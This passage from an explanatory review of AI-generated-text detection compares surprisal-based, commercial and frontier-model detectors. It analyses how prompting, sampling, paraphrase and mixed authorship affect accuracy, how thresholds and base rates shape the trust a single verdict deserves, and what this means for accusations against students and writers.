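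The Chinese figures use thresholds set on Chinese human texts from the test itself. The Binoculars threshold for Russian was not set this way. DetectGPT's AUROC, which needs no threshold, was only 2.5 points lower in Russian than in English. With both languages pooled, it was 58.2%, lower than for either alone, as would be expected if typical scores differ between languages.

Chen and Khisti used Llama-3.2-1B as the scoring model for German and a small Qwen model for Chinese. Each should predict text in its language far better than GPT-2 Large does. This may have helped every detector in their test, but it can't explain SurpMark's lead if the other detectors used the same scoring models, as their description suggests.

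SurpMark's same-language reference corpora and its use of surprisal transitions are therefore the most likely reasons for its 57-point lead over Fast-DetectGPT at 5% FPR. Traces of how the Chinese human answers were collected could also explain part of the lead.

Two experiments would help to separate these causes. Running SurpMark on the Chinese answers with English reference corpora and the same scoring model would show how much the language of the references matters. The second experiment would set Binoculars' threshold on human-written Russian texts and run it on LLMTrace again. If it still missed most of the machine texts, its score does not work on those texts; otherwise, the problem was the threshold.

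## What do prompting, paraphrase and mixed authorship do to accuracy?

Many benchmarks create machine text by having a model continue a human passage, as Chen and Khisti did from the first 30 tokens of each passage. This keeps the human and machine texts on the same subject, but few people use a chat model this way. They ask for an essay or a review, perhaps describe the tone they want, and then edit the result or paste parts of it into their own writing.

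A model continuing a human's text may keep the writer's style, but its reply to an instruction is more likely to be in its own. Chen and Khisti did not run their detectors on both kinds of text from the same models, so the evidence comes from separate experiments on prompts, sampling settings and editing.

### Prompts that contain human examples

Xia and colleagues varied the prompt most systematically. They had seven language models write counterparts to 12,000 human abstracts, news articles, reviews and answers under six kinds of prompt, which gave 504,000 machine texts. The simplest prompt supplied only details such as the title and length. Others added one or three human texts as examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or had the model criticise and revise its own draft. They trained a classifier on each combination of prompt, model and kind of text, then tested it again on texts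 that differed only in the prompt used.

The classifiers were nearly perfect on text from the prompt they were trained on, and most changes of prompt lowered accuracy only slightly. The exception was the prompt with three human examples. Accuracy fell to 80–89% when classifiers trained on another prompt were tested on this one, or the reverse. Three examples probably show the model quite well what the human texts in that collection look like.

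To explain the losses, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features. For each feature, they took the gap between human and machine texts in the training data, subtracted the same gap in the test data, and correlated the result with accuracy. The highest overall correlation was only 0.12 across changes of prompt, for the present tense, and 0.42 across changes of source model, for the past tense. Correlations in single combinations could exceed 0.7, as with the number of short sentences in reviews by a Llama model.

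These correlations are hard to interpret. With 36 accuracy figures per combination, the best of 80 unrelated features would reach a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. The method also keeps the sign of the change, so if moving from prompt A to prompt B lowers accuracy as much as moving from B to A, the two effects cancel out. The losses with three examples went in both directions, so a linguistic feature could cause them and still show almost no correlation.

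Chen and Khisti tested how training-free detectors perform when prompts ask GPT-J-6B for a casual, human style. SurpMark's reference corpora came from ordinary prompts. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Stories, ordinary | Stories, casual | News, ordinary | News, casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lastde++ | 96.96 | 84.24 | 85.38 | 69.79 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 93.80 | 85.95 | 78.60 | 75.44 |
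| SurpMark | 97.60 | 95.62 | 88.35 | 86.37 |

SurpMark lost 2 points on each collection and Lastde++ lost 13 to 16. (Chen and Khisti's main results list Lastde++ at 95.96 on the ordinary stories, so its loss there may be a point smaller.) Putting casual texts into SurpMark's machine corpus as well did not help. SurpMark then scored 94.30 on stories and 84.44 on news, slightly lower than with the ordinary corpus, though the differences are small enough to be chance.

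GPT-J-6B is a poor model for this test. It dates from 2021 and was not trained to follow instructions, so it treats a request for a casual style as more text to continue. The experiment shows that a different prompt can change the scores, but it is weak evidence about current chat models, which would follow the request.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

Software can also change how it picks tokens. Besides top-k and nucleus sampling, the main setting is the temperature $T$, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

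*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* used Llama-3.2-3B to write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 settings. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3, while the machine texts had a perplexity of 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5, 11.1 at 0.9, 38.1 at 1.0 and over 7,000 at 1.2. Across all the settings, AUROC ranged from nearly perfect to 1%. The extreme temperatures matter little in practice, because they produce nonsense that any reader would notice. The machine texts passed the human level between 0.9 and 1.0, which is more worrying because those are ordinary settings. Scores based on fluctuation may be a little more robust than average log-probability, since Luo and colleagues found that these scores lost accuracy more slowly as sampling became looser.

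Chen and Khisti changed one setting at a time from a default of temperature 1 and no nucleus cut-off, with a top-k of 50 for Gemma-7B. The table gives AUROC in percent, and SurpMark uses seven levels.

| Source and setting | SurpMark | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B news, default | 72.97 | 63.20 | 65.68 |
| Gemma-7B news, top-k of 40 | 77.88 | 68.70 | 69.42 |
| Gemma-7B news, nucleus of 0.96 | 80.90 | 80.41 | 81.43 |
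| Gemma-7B news, temperature 0.7 | 93.57 | 95.99 | 93.15 |
| GPT-5-Chat stories, default | 83.73 | 30.01 | 30.64 |
| GPT-5-Chat stories, nucleus of 0.96 | 77.32 | 41.61 | 45.15 |
| GPT-5-Chat stories, temperature 0.7 | 77.08 | 57.54 | 57.26 |

Tighter sampling made Gemma-7B's news easier for all three detectors to detect, but SurpMark no longer led at a temperature of 0.7. On GPT-5-Chat's stories, tighter sampling raised the other two detectors' scores but lowered SurpMark's by 6 to 7 points. Each of those SurpMark figures has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so some of the drop could be chance. Chen and Khisti don't specify whether they rebuilt the machine corpus under each new setting. If they didn't, a mismatch between the corpus and the stories may also have lowered SurpMark's score.

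### What a score below guessing means

Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 30% on GPT-5-Chat's default stories, which means it rated the human story as more machine-like in 70% of human-machine pairs. Its scores therefore do differ between the two kinds of story, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector assumes.

Two simpler scores may explain this. Under GPT-2 Large, GPT-5-Chat's stories have only slightly lower average surprisal than human ones (an AUROC of 62%), but clearly lower entropy (75% with the score reversed). Fast-DetectGPT subtracts actual surprisal from expected surprisal, which is the entropy, so the machine stories get the lower score.

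Reversing Fast-DetectGPT's score would raise its AUROC to 70% on these stories but lower it from 92% to 8% on stories by Gemini-1.5-Flash. Even for GPT-5-Chat alone, whether the score should be reversed depends on the temperature.

The effect on verdicts is worse than the AUROC suggests. Lastde++ detected none of GPT-5-Chat's stories at the fixed threshold its developers recommend. SurpMark had an F1 of 75% with its threshold at zero.

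### Paraphrase and noise on DetectRL

Chen and Khisti also tested SurpMark on altered texts from the *DetectRL* benchmark. A language model polished some texts, a paraphrasing model called DIPPER reworded others, and a translation program translated others into another language and back. Two further sets contain misspellings or substituted words. The reference corpora stayed unaltered. The table gives AUROC in percent.

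| Test texts | SurpMark | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (three genres) | 81–90 | 70–71 | 56–71 |
| Polished | 99.21 | 83.47 | 82.37 |
| Reworded by DIPPER | 99.45 | 94.70 | 92.82 |
| Translated and back | 99.79 | 97.69 | 94.31 |
| Character noise | 99.80 | 97.23 | 83.86 |
| Word noise | 99.59 | 98.82 | 90.75 |

All three detectors did far better on the paraphrased texts than on the originals. Chen and Khisti call this a sign of "strong robustness", but a robust detector would do about as well on both.

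Chen and Khisti altered the human texts as well as the machine texts. Applying the same random alteration to both classes cannot improve the best possible detector, because that detector could already include the alteration as a first step. A weaker detector can improve, but it is hard to see why adding misspellings to all the texts would raise Fast-DetectGPT from about 70% to 97%. Fast-DetectGPT uses no reference corpus, so the cause must be in the test texts.

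The most likely cause is that the alterations changed the human texts more than the machine texts. Misspellings raise surprisal, so extra misspellings in the human texts would push the two classes apart. *DetectRL* reports a similar effect, in which noise in human texts seemed to help training-free detectors. The altered and unaltered test sets may also contain different documents. The unaltered tests separate the genres, while the altered tests report one figure for each alteration.

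Two checks would help. One is to count the edits in each text and see whether that count alone separates the classes. The other is to make four versions of the same set of documents, with edits to only the human texts, only the machine texts, both, or neither. Until someone does this, the 99% figures are not evidence that SurpMark withstands paraphrase.

A smaller experiment by Chen and Khisti gives more believable results. They used another paraphrasing model to rewrite test texts from three older source models. SurpMark's AUROC fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points, and that of the other two detectors fell by roughly 1 to 5. All three sets were easy before paraphrasing, with SurpMark scoring 94% or higher, so the experiment doesn't show how paraphrasing affects detection of text from a model such as GPT-5-Chat.

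The more realistic test alters only the machine texts. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) did this with texts from the RAID benchmark, setting thresholds to flag 5% of unaltered human texts. Binoculars caught 81% of paraphrased machine texts and 79% of those with alternative spellings. Average log-probability caught 28% of the paraphrased texts and 59% of those with alternative spellings. Paraphrase therefore hurts some scores much more than others, and neither detector came close to the near-perfect rates on DetectRL.

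Accuracy also depends on the kind of paraphrase. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors on two paraphrase problems, which it calls plagiarism evasion and authorship obfuscation. The detectors coped with the first but failed on the second.

### Texts with two authors

A detector that gives one verdict for a whole text combines the evidence from all its writers. The invented two-level tables used to explain SurpMark's score show the effect. In those tables, 100 typical machine transitions have a log-likelihood ratio of about +3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 that a machine wrote them, and 100 typical human transitions have a ratio of about −5.0. A text containing both has a ratio of −1.7, so SurpMark would classify it as human at odds of 5 to 1, although a machine wrote half of it.

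Chen and Khisti tested mixed texts by inserting machine sentences into DetectRL's human texts and human sentences into its machine texts. With mixing, SurpMark's AUROC rose from 87% to 94% on abstracts and from 81% to 84% on stories, and fell from 90% to 88% on reviews. Mixing should make the classes more alike, so the increases are suspicious in the same way as the paraphrase results.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari worked out how much human text it takes to make detection impossible. In their model, each token comes from the machine with probability $1-\epsilon$ and from any other source with probability $\epsilon$. For a given human writer, they find the word and context where the machine's probability exceeds the writer's by the largest factor. $D_0$ is the logarithm of that factor for the writer who is closest to the machine in this sense. No detector can work reliably if

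$$\epsilon \ge 1 - e^{-D_0}$$

The two-level tables show why. A surprising token follows 20% of predictable tokens in the machine table and 28% in the human table. If surprising tokens replace a random 10% of the tokens in those positions, the machine's rate becomes 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%, the same as the human rate. After a surprising token, the rates are 15% and 35%, and matching them requires replacing 23.5% of the tokens. With both replacements, the machine text can follow the human table exactly, and a longer text doesn't make it easier to detect.

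Below the boundary, there is provably a test for which both kinds of error approach zero as the text gets longer. But nobody can calculate the boundary for real writing, because that would require knowing every writer's probabilities in every context. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the text must be.

Their experiment is more useful in practice. They had three models continue human-written openings for about 220 tokens, then replaced parts of the continuations with human passages. The table gives the share of machine texts detected at a target FPR of 5%. The entropy gap is the difference between expected and actual surprisal, so it is closely related to Fast-DetectGPT.

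| Detector | No human text | 20% human text | 20% human text, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 92.0% | 58.8% | 85.7% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| Average log-probability | 62.6% | 9.2% | 16.8% |

Replacing a fifth of the text reduced Binoculars' detections by more than a third. The other two detectors also lost a large share of their detections, even though they had the advantage of scoring with the source model itself. Inserted passages may be especially hard to predict because they don't follow from the text before them, so text that two authors wrote together might reduce detection less.

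Clipping the scores of very surprising tokens, as kNNProxy also does, recovered most of the loss for Binoculars and the entropy gap. For five of the seven detectors in the study, clipping lowered the share of texts caught by 3 to 5 points when the texts had no human passages. It helped much less against the alterations in RAID, and did not change Binoculars' results on paraphrased texts. SurpMark already has a similar limit, because it treats all tokens above its highest boundary the same, but Li, Chakraborty and Tewari did not test the limit's effect.

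Some of the same difficulty exists in texts that a machine wrote alone. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, found sentences that occur word for word in both human and machine texts in all four collections they examined. Stock phrases such as a thank-you for a letter carry no evidence about their author. If a share $\alpha$ of a machine text's sentences is human-like in this sense and sentences are independent, the number of sentences that the best detector needs grows in proportion to

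$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

A detector needs four times as many sentences when half of them are human-like. Wu and colleagues therefore filter out passages that look clearly human before scoring the rest. They have to filter every text because the author isn't known in advance, so human texts also lose some of their most human-like passages. A threshold set on unfiltered texts would then probably flag too many human texts as machine-written.

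### Finding where the author changes

A detector can try to mark which parts of a text a machine wrote instead of giving one verdict on the whole text. Judging each sentence separately works badly because a sentence contains little evidence. In the two-level example, 20 machine transitions give odds of only about 2 to 1.

In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) borrow a method for finding sudden shifts in a series of measurements.

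1. It scores each sentence with a detector such as Fast-DetectGPT.
2. For each possible boundary within a stretch of text, it compares the average score before the boundary, $\bar{Y}_1$, with the average after it, $\bar{Y}_2$. If there are $n_1$ sentences before and $n_2$ after, the evidence for a change is $\sqrt{n_1 n_2/(n_1+n_2)}\;|\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_2|$.
3. It does this for many random stretches, takes the shortest one in which the evidence exceeds a threshold, and places a boundary at the strongest point. It then repeats the search on either side.
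4. It scores each resulting segment as a whole and sorts the segments into two groups. The group with the higher average counts as machine-written.

Suppose six sentences score 2.8, 3.1, 2.5, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The evidence for a boundary is 3.18 after the third sentence, 2.51 after the second and 2.25 after the fourth, so the method would place the boundary after the third.

Short sentences have noisy scores, which can produce false boundaries. A weighted version gives more weight to longer sentences, or to those whose scores are expected to vary less. Li, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no other method using the same sentence scores can locate a change much more precisely than this version with suitable weights.

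The test documents for both versions were human-written, with one part rewritten by models including GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5. The table gives WindowDiff, an error measure (lower is better) that slides a window along the text and checks whether each window contains the right number of boundaries.

| Method | Wikipedia answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted change points | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
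| Unweighted change points | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| TextTiling | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Pooling sentences clearly helps on news and stories. TextTiling, an older program that divides texts by topic, found no boundaries in these documents, so its row shows the error from predicting none. On stories, though, the change-point methods barely beat it. The weighted version also found too many boundaries, about 2.7 in news documents that had only one. Weighting made a difference mainly in a separate test where paragraph lengths varied a lot.

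These results use sentence scores from AdaDetectGPT, which is related to Fast-DetectGPT but uses training data, so they don't show how well a fully training-free version would work.

The last step creates a risk for human writers because the method must label one group of segments as machine-written whenever it finds a boundary, even a false one in a text written entirely by a person. Comparing each segment with human and machine corpora would avoid this, since every segment could be labeled human. SurpMark could make that comparison, but its accuracy drops quickly on texts shorter than about 150 tokens, and many of the segments would be shorter than that.

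Segmentation also assumes that each segment has a single author. When a model polishes a person's entire draft, no boundary separates the human writing from the machine writing.

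## How far can a verdict on one text be trusted, and do other detectors do better?

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, but a teacher or an editor needs a verdict on one text. How far that verdict can be trusted depends on the threshold and on the share of tested texts that are machine-written, and AUROC doesn't account for either.

### Where to put the threshold

SurpMark's natural threshold of zero gave 94–100% of the best possible F1 in tests by Chen and Khisti. Zero is therefore a good threshold for maximising F1 on a test set that is half human and half machine, but few users have that goal. The F1 of 75% on GPT-5-Chat's stories is not far above the 67% you would get by flagging every text in such a set.

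Other detectors come with a fixed threshold, such as 0.901 for Binoculars, which their developers chose on particular collections of texts. Such a threshold can produce more false positives on other kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a threshold at which an open version of Pangram, a commercial trained detector, flagged 1% of human texts in an English benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false positives clustered by website, so page templates probably caused many of them.

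A user can also score human texts of the right kind and set the threshold to flag a chosen share of them. With thresholds set this way, SurpMark caught 31.33% of GPT-5-Chat's news texts at 1% FPR and 37.33% at 5%. These figures are modest for a detector with an AUROC of 84–87% on the same kind of text, and they are uncertain because the test had only 150 human texts. If a threshold wrongly flags one of 150 human texts, there is about a one in twenty chance that the true FPR is above 3%.

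### What a flag is worth

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 texts, of which 100 are machine-written, and SurpMark does as well on them as it did on news written by GPT-5-Chat. At 1% FPR it flags about 31 machine texts and 9 human ones, so 78% of the flags are correct. If the authors' writing differs from the reference corpus and the real FPR is 5%, SurpMark flags about 37 machine texts and 45 human ones, and only 45% of the flags are correct.

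In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts is machine-written, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

| Machine-written share of all texts | Flags that are right at 1% FPR | Flags that are right at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 7% |
| 10% | 78% | 45% |
| 50% | 97% | 88% |

The same detector is therefore fairly reliable where half the texts are machine-written and nearly useless where 1% are. A text that passes may also still be machine-written. In the journal example at 1% FPR, 69 of the 960 unflagged texts (7%) are machine-written, compared with 10% of all the texts.

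A threshold of zero does worse in this setting. SurpMark reached an AUROC of 84% on this news with six levels. If its scores follow normal curves, a threshold of zero would flag about 76% of machine texts and about 24% of human ones. With 100 machine texts and 900 human ones in the 1,000, it would flag 76 machine texts and 216 human ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

The odds of just under 3 to 1 calculated earlier for a typical 150-token news text by GPT-5-Chat assume that human and machine sources were equally likely beforehand. If one text in ten is machine-written, the odds are 1 to 9 before the text is scored and about 1 to 3 afterwards, which is a 25% probability that it is machine-written. The log-likelihood ratio has to exceed 2.2, the logarithm of 9, before a text is more likely machine-written than not. For a user who considers a false accusation ten times as bad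 as a miss, the cut-off rises to 4.5, the logarithm of 90. Few texts of this length would reach it.

Running a second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that both the open Pangram model and Binoculars flagged 5,278 (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Requiring both detectors to flag a text would greatly reduce false positives but increase misses. Combining two detectors based on surprisal would probably help less, because predictable human prose can mislead both.

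### What statistical guarantees promise

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee, and it matters which error it limits. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, modify Fast-DetectGPT by passing each log-probability through a function $w$, which they learn from human texts:

$$T_w = \frac{\sum_t \left[ w(\log q_t(X_t)) - \mathbb{E}\, w(\log q_t(\tilde{X}_t)) \right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}\left( w(\log q_t(\tilde{X}_t)) \right)}}$$

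Here $q_t$ is the source model's distribution at position $t$, $X_t$ is the token in the text and $\tilde{X}_t$ is a token drawn from $q_t$. If the source model wrote the text by sampling from $q_t$, every term in the numerator is zero on average, given the tokens before it. $T_w$ then approaches a standard normal distribution as the text gets longer, by a version of the central limit theorem. A threshold of −1.645 will therefore miss about 5% of long machine texts.

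This limits how many machine texts are missed, but it doesn't limit false accusations. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, notes that neither Fast-DetectGPT nor AdaDetectGPT controls the false positive rate. The argument also depends on the source model's own probabilities, which a user seldom has. Fast-DetectGPT usually scores human texts around 0 and machine texts around 3, so a threshold of −1.645 would miss very few machine texts but would also flag nearly all the human ones.

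The detector in the 2026 paper is designed to limit how often human texts are flagged as machine-written, the error that matters to an accused writer. It is a classifier trained on machine texts and on human texts written before ChatGPT, which come from 18 datasets in eight subject areas. On the detector's website, a user picks a subject area and a significance level (5% by default), which is the largest share of human texts the detector is meant to flag.

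Such a guarantee has to be based on known human texts, so it no longer holds for writers from a different population, as with Janga and Zhan's ranking method. Suppose human scores follow a normal curve and the threshold flags 1% of them. For a group of writers whose average score is 0.68 standard deviations more machine-like, the FPR is 5%, and at one standard deviation it is 9%. The detector's output would not show the change. Choosing a subject area helps only if its texts resemble the one under test, and even two kinds of legal text can differ greatly in predictability.

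The guarantee has two further limits, even when the known texts come from the right population. It covers an average over writers, so an FPR of 1% could mean that 5% of writers have a style that the detector flags one time in five, while it never flags anyone else. It also doesn't limit the share of flags that are wrong, which was 22% in the journal example even though the FPR was exactly 1%.

### Estimating a share instead of judging a text

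A detector too weak to judge one text can still measure how much of a collection is machine-written, because researchers can use its error rates to correct the total without knowing which texts it misjudged. The simplest method uses word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human abstracts and 12% of machine ones, and researchers find it in 4% of new abstracts. If the new abstracts are a mixture of the two kinds, the machine share is (4 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 20%. With 10,000 abstracts, the standard error is only 2 percentage points. But an abstract that contains the word has a 60% chance of being machine-written, and one without it has an 18% chance.

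Real studies combine many words and can take the human frequencies from older texts. For example, Kobak and colleagues (2025) compared the vocabulary of recent biomedical abstracts with that of earlier years and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 PubMed abstracts, a figure also cited by Zhou and colleagues (2026).

The same subtraction works for a detector's flags:

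$$\text{machine share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the journal example at 1% FPR, SurpMark flags 4.03% of the texts, and the formula gives the correct 10%: (4.03 − 1) / (31.33 − 1). But if the real FPR is 5%, SurpMark flags 8.23%, and an analyst who still assumes the old error rates would estimate 24%. An estimate for a collection therefore needs error rates measured on the same kind of text, just as a verdict on one text does. These rates are easier to get for a collection, because the FPR can be measured on older texts from the same source.

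Visokay and colleagues applied this idea to 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They treated every flag in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a false positive and estimated separate false-positive rates by language, page length, type of web address and how well connected the site was. They used labelled benchmarks to estimate the share of machine texts caught. Their statistical model combined results from the open Pangram model and Binoculars, which they ran only on English pages, and accounted for the uncertainty in both error rates. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

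They also checked that the open model's flags on the older snapshots were errors. In a sample of 20,100 pages from those snapshots, the open model had flagged 1,593, while the commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2, neither of which the open model had flagged.

Pages that combine English with another language show most clearly that the machine share can be estimated precisely even when verdicts on single pages are unreliable. The estimated share for these pages was 20.2%, with an interval less than two points wide. But if the open model catches 72.5% of machine pages, as it did on English benchmarks it was not trained on, only about 39% of the pages it flags in this group are machine-written. On English-only pages, where the FPR is lower and the machine share is higher, the figure is about 89%.

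The interval doesn't cover every source of error. The machine texts in the benchmarks come mostly from older models, and the two detectors tend to miss the same machine texts, which pushes the estimate down. Old pages also can't show whether people now write more like language models. The statistical model allows error rates to change after 2021, but there are no recent pages known for certain to be written by humans with which to measure that change.

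### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors are trained classifiers, and the best of them make far fewer errors than any training-free detector described so far. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open RoBERTa classifier on texts that included news, fiction, blogs, reviews and résumés. The labels were reliable because the researchers took the human passages from existing collections and generated the machine ones themselves.

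Jabarian and Imas propose that users decide what false positive rate (FPR) they can tolerate before they compare detectors. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Its error rates stayed near zero on passages of under 50 words and on text put through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites machine text to evade detection. The two flags in 20,100 old web pages, which are much messier text, are further evidence of a low FPR.

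A later test is less reassuring about humanizers and edited text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They also had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract or write a new one from the article. The table gives the share flagged at a threshold of 0.50.

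| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2013–2015, unaltered | 0% | 0% |
| Published 2023–2025, unaltered | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–2015, rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025, rewritten from the abstract alone | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| 2023–2025, newly written from the article | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All machine versions, after a humanizer | under 4% | 4% or less |

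The zeros come from 306 abstracts, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%. Nobody knows who wrote the recent abstracts, so the flags on them may be correct. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theological prose alone does not trigger them. Greater use of language models by recent theology authors explains the difference at least as well.

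The paper treats the rewrites as a stand-in for the editing help that many universities allow, and concludes that honest users face more risk than cheats who use a humanizer. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because the model was told to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A detector that flags such a text is right about the wording, but a university can't tell from the flag whose ideas the text contains.

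The humanizer result is harder to dismiss because over 95% of the machine-written abstracts escaped both detectors after rewriting, though Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense. A detector with a low false positive rate can be trusted when it flags a text, but it may still miss many machine-written texts, so a pass is little evidence that a person wrote the text.

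### Frontier models as detectors

A user can also ask a current language model who wrote a text, which requires no classifier, reference corpus or token probabilities. This used to work badly, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) show in *Frontier models need only one text* that it now works about as well as the best commercial detector.

In a study published on December 1, 2026, ten models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, whose labels served as the ground truth. Each model received one document at a time and a fixed prompt, with no examples and no web access. It had to list its evidence and then estimate how much of the prose a machine had written, from 0 to 1. An estimate of at least 0.5 counted as a flag. The last column below applies the measured rates to a collection in which 10% of texts are machine-written.

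| Detector | Fully machine-written texts caught | FPR on English human texts | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% | 83% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | Nearly 100% |

These results are far better than SurpMark's 31% at 1% FPR, but the tests were not equally hard. The documents averaged 751 words, while SurpMark's news texts had at most 200 tokens and all came from GPT-5-Chat. Desai and colleagues did not run surprisal-based detectors on their documents, so we don't know how large the gap would be on the same texts.

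The false positive rates come from 9,687 human texts, of which Carbon flagged one (about 0.01%) and Pangram none. The researchers had first removed 2,002 other human documents, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation or machine-written additions. With those documents included, Carbon's false positive rate was about 0.3%. Its true rate on ordinary mixed collections probably lies between the two.

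The models may also have seen public benchmarks in training. On 200 stories from after their training cut-offs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, which suggests that memorization explains little of the result. The researchers also tried 1,000 news articles published after the models' release. These had no certain labels, so the researchers used Pangram's verdicts. The frontier models flagged 0.5–5% of the articles Pangram considered human. These figures measure agreement between detectors, not accuracy, and one of the co-authors works at Pangram Labs. If the 5% were all errors, about a third of the flags from the model with that rate would be wrong in a collection with 10% machine text.

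Mixed authorship is difficult here too. Carbon caught 81% of texts in which a machine had written or edited the prose but a person had supplied the ideas. In one benchmark's lightest version, the median edit changed only 2% of the words, so labelling such a text human may be more sensible, even though it counts as a miss.

Unlike a surprisal score, a frontier model's verdict comes with quotations and reasons that an accused writer can answer, but the reasons can be bad. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models existed. When it used that argument on machine-written prose with human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. However, changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four of its verdicts, so the date rarely determined the verdict.

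The models' general ability seems to drive these results. On a smaller sample, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Cost is no longer a reason to prefer a specialised detector either, since GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram $376 at standard prices. A surprisal-based detector still has the advantage that a user can run it privately on a small model and inspect every step of the calculation.

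### When the verdict is about a person

Moorhouse and Jia (2026) write in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that some universities set a detector score above which disciplinary action may follow. Universities often decide such cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a charge must be more likely true than not. A fixed score cannot establish this, because the probability also depends on how common machine-written work is in the course. In the journal example with an FPR of 5%, a flag alone would not meet this standard.

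Detectors that estimate how much of a text is machine-written can also get the amount wrong. Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with different amounts of machine text through Turnitin, a plagiarism checker with an AI detector. The results, reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), suggest that Turnitin may overstate light use of a language model and understate heavy use. A university that punishes by percentage could then treat light and heavy users more alike than it intends.

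According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*, the University of Waterloo dropped Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025 because it was unreliable and risked wrongful accusations, and Curtin University followed in January 2026.

Professional writers face similar accusations with fewer formal protections. Johnston's NPR report *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes writers who say that editors' detection tools wrongly flagged their work, and who don't know why. Some fear damage to their reputations and jobs before they can prove a detector wrong.

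Disputes over two literary prizes show how hard such cases are to settle. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine. An investigation cleared the author. In October, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they described the case.

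A more accurate detector would not have supplied the missing ground truth in either case. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work. This evidence is about how the particular text was written, and it doesn't depend on whether its author writes like the people in a reference corpus.
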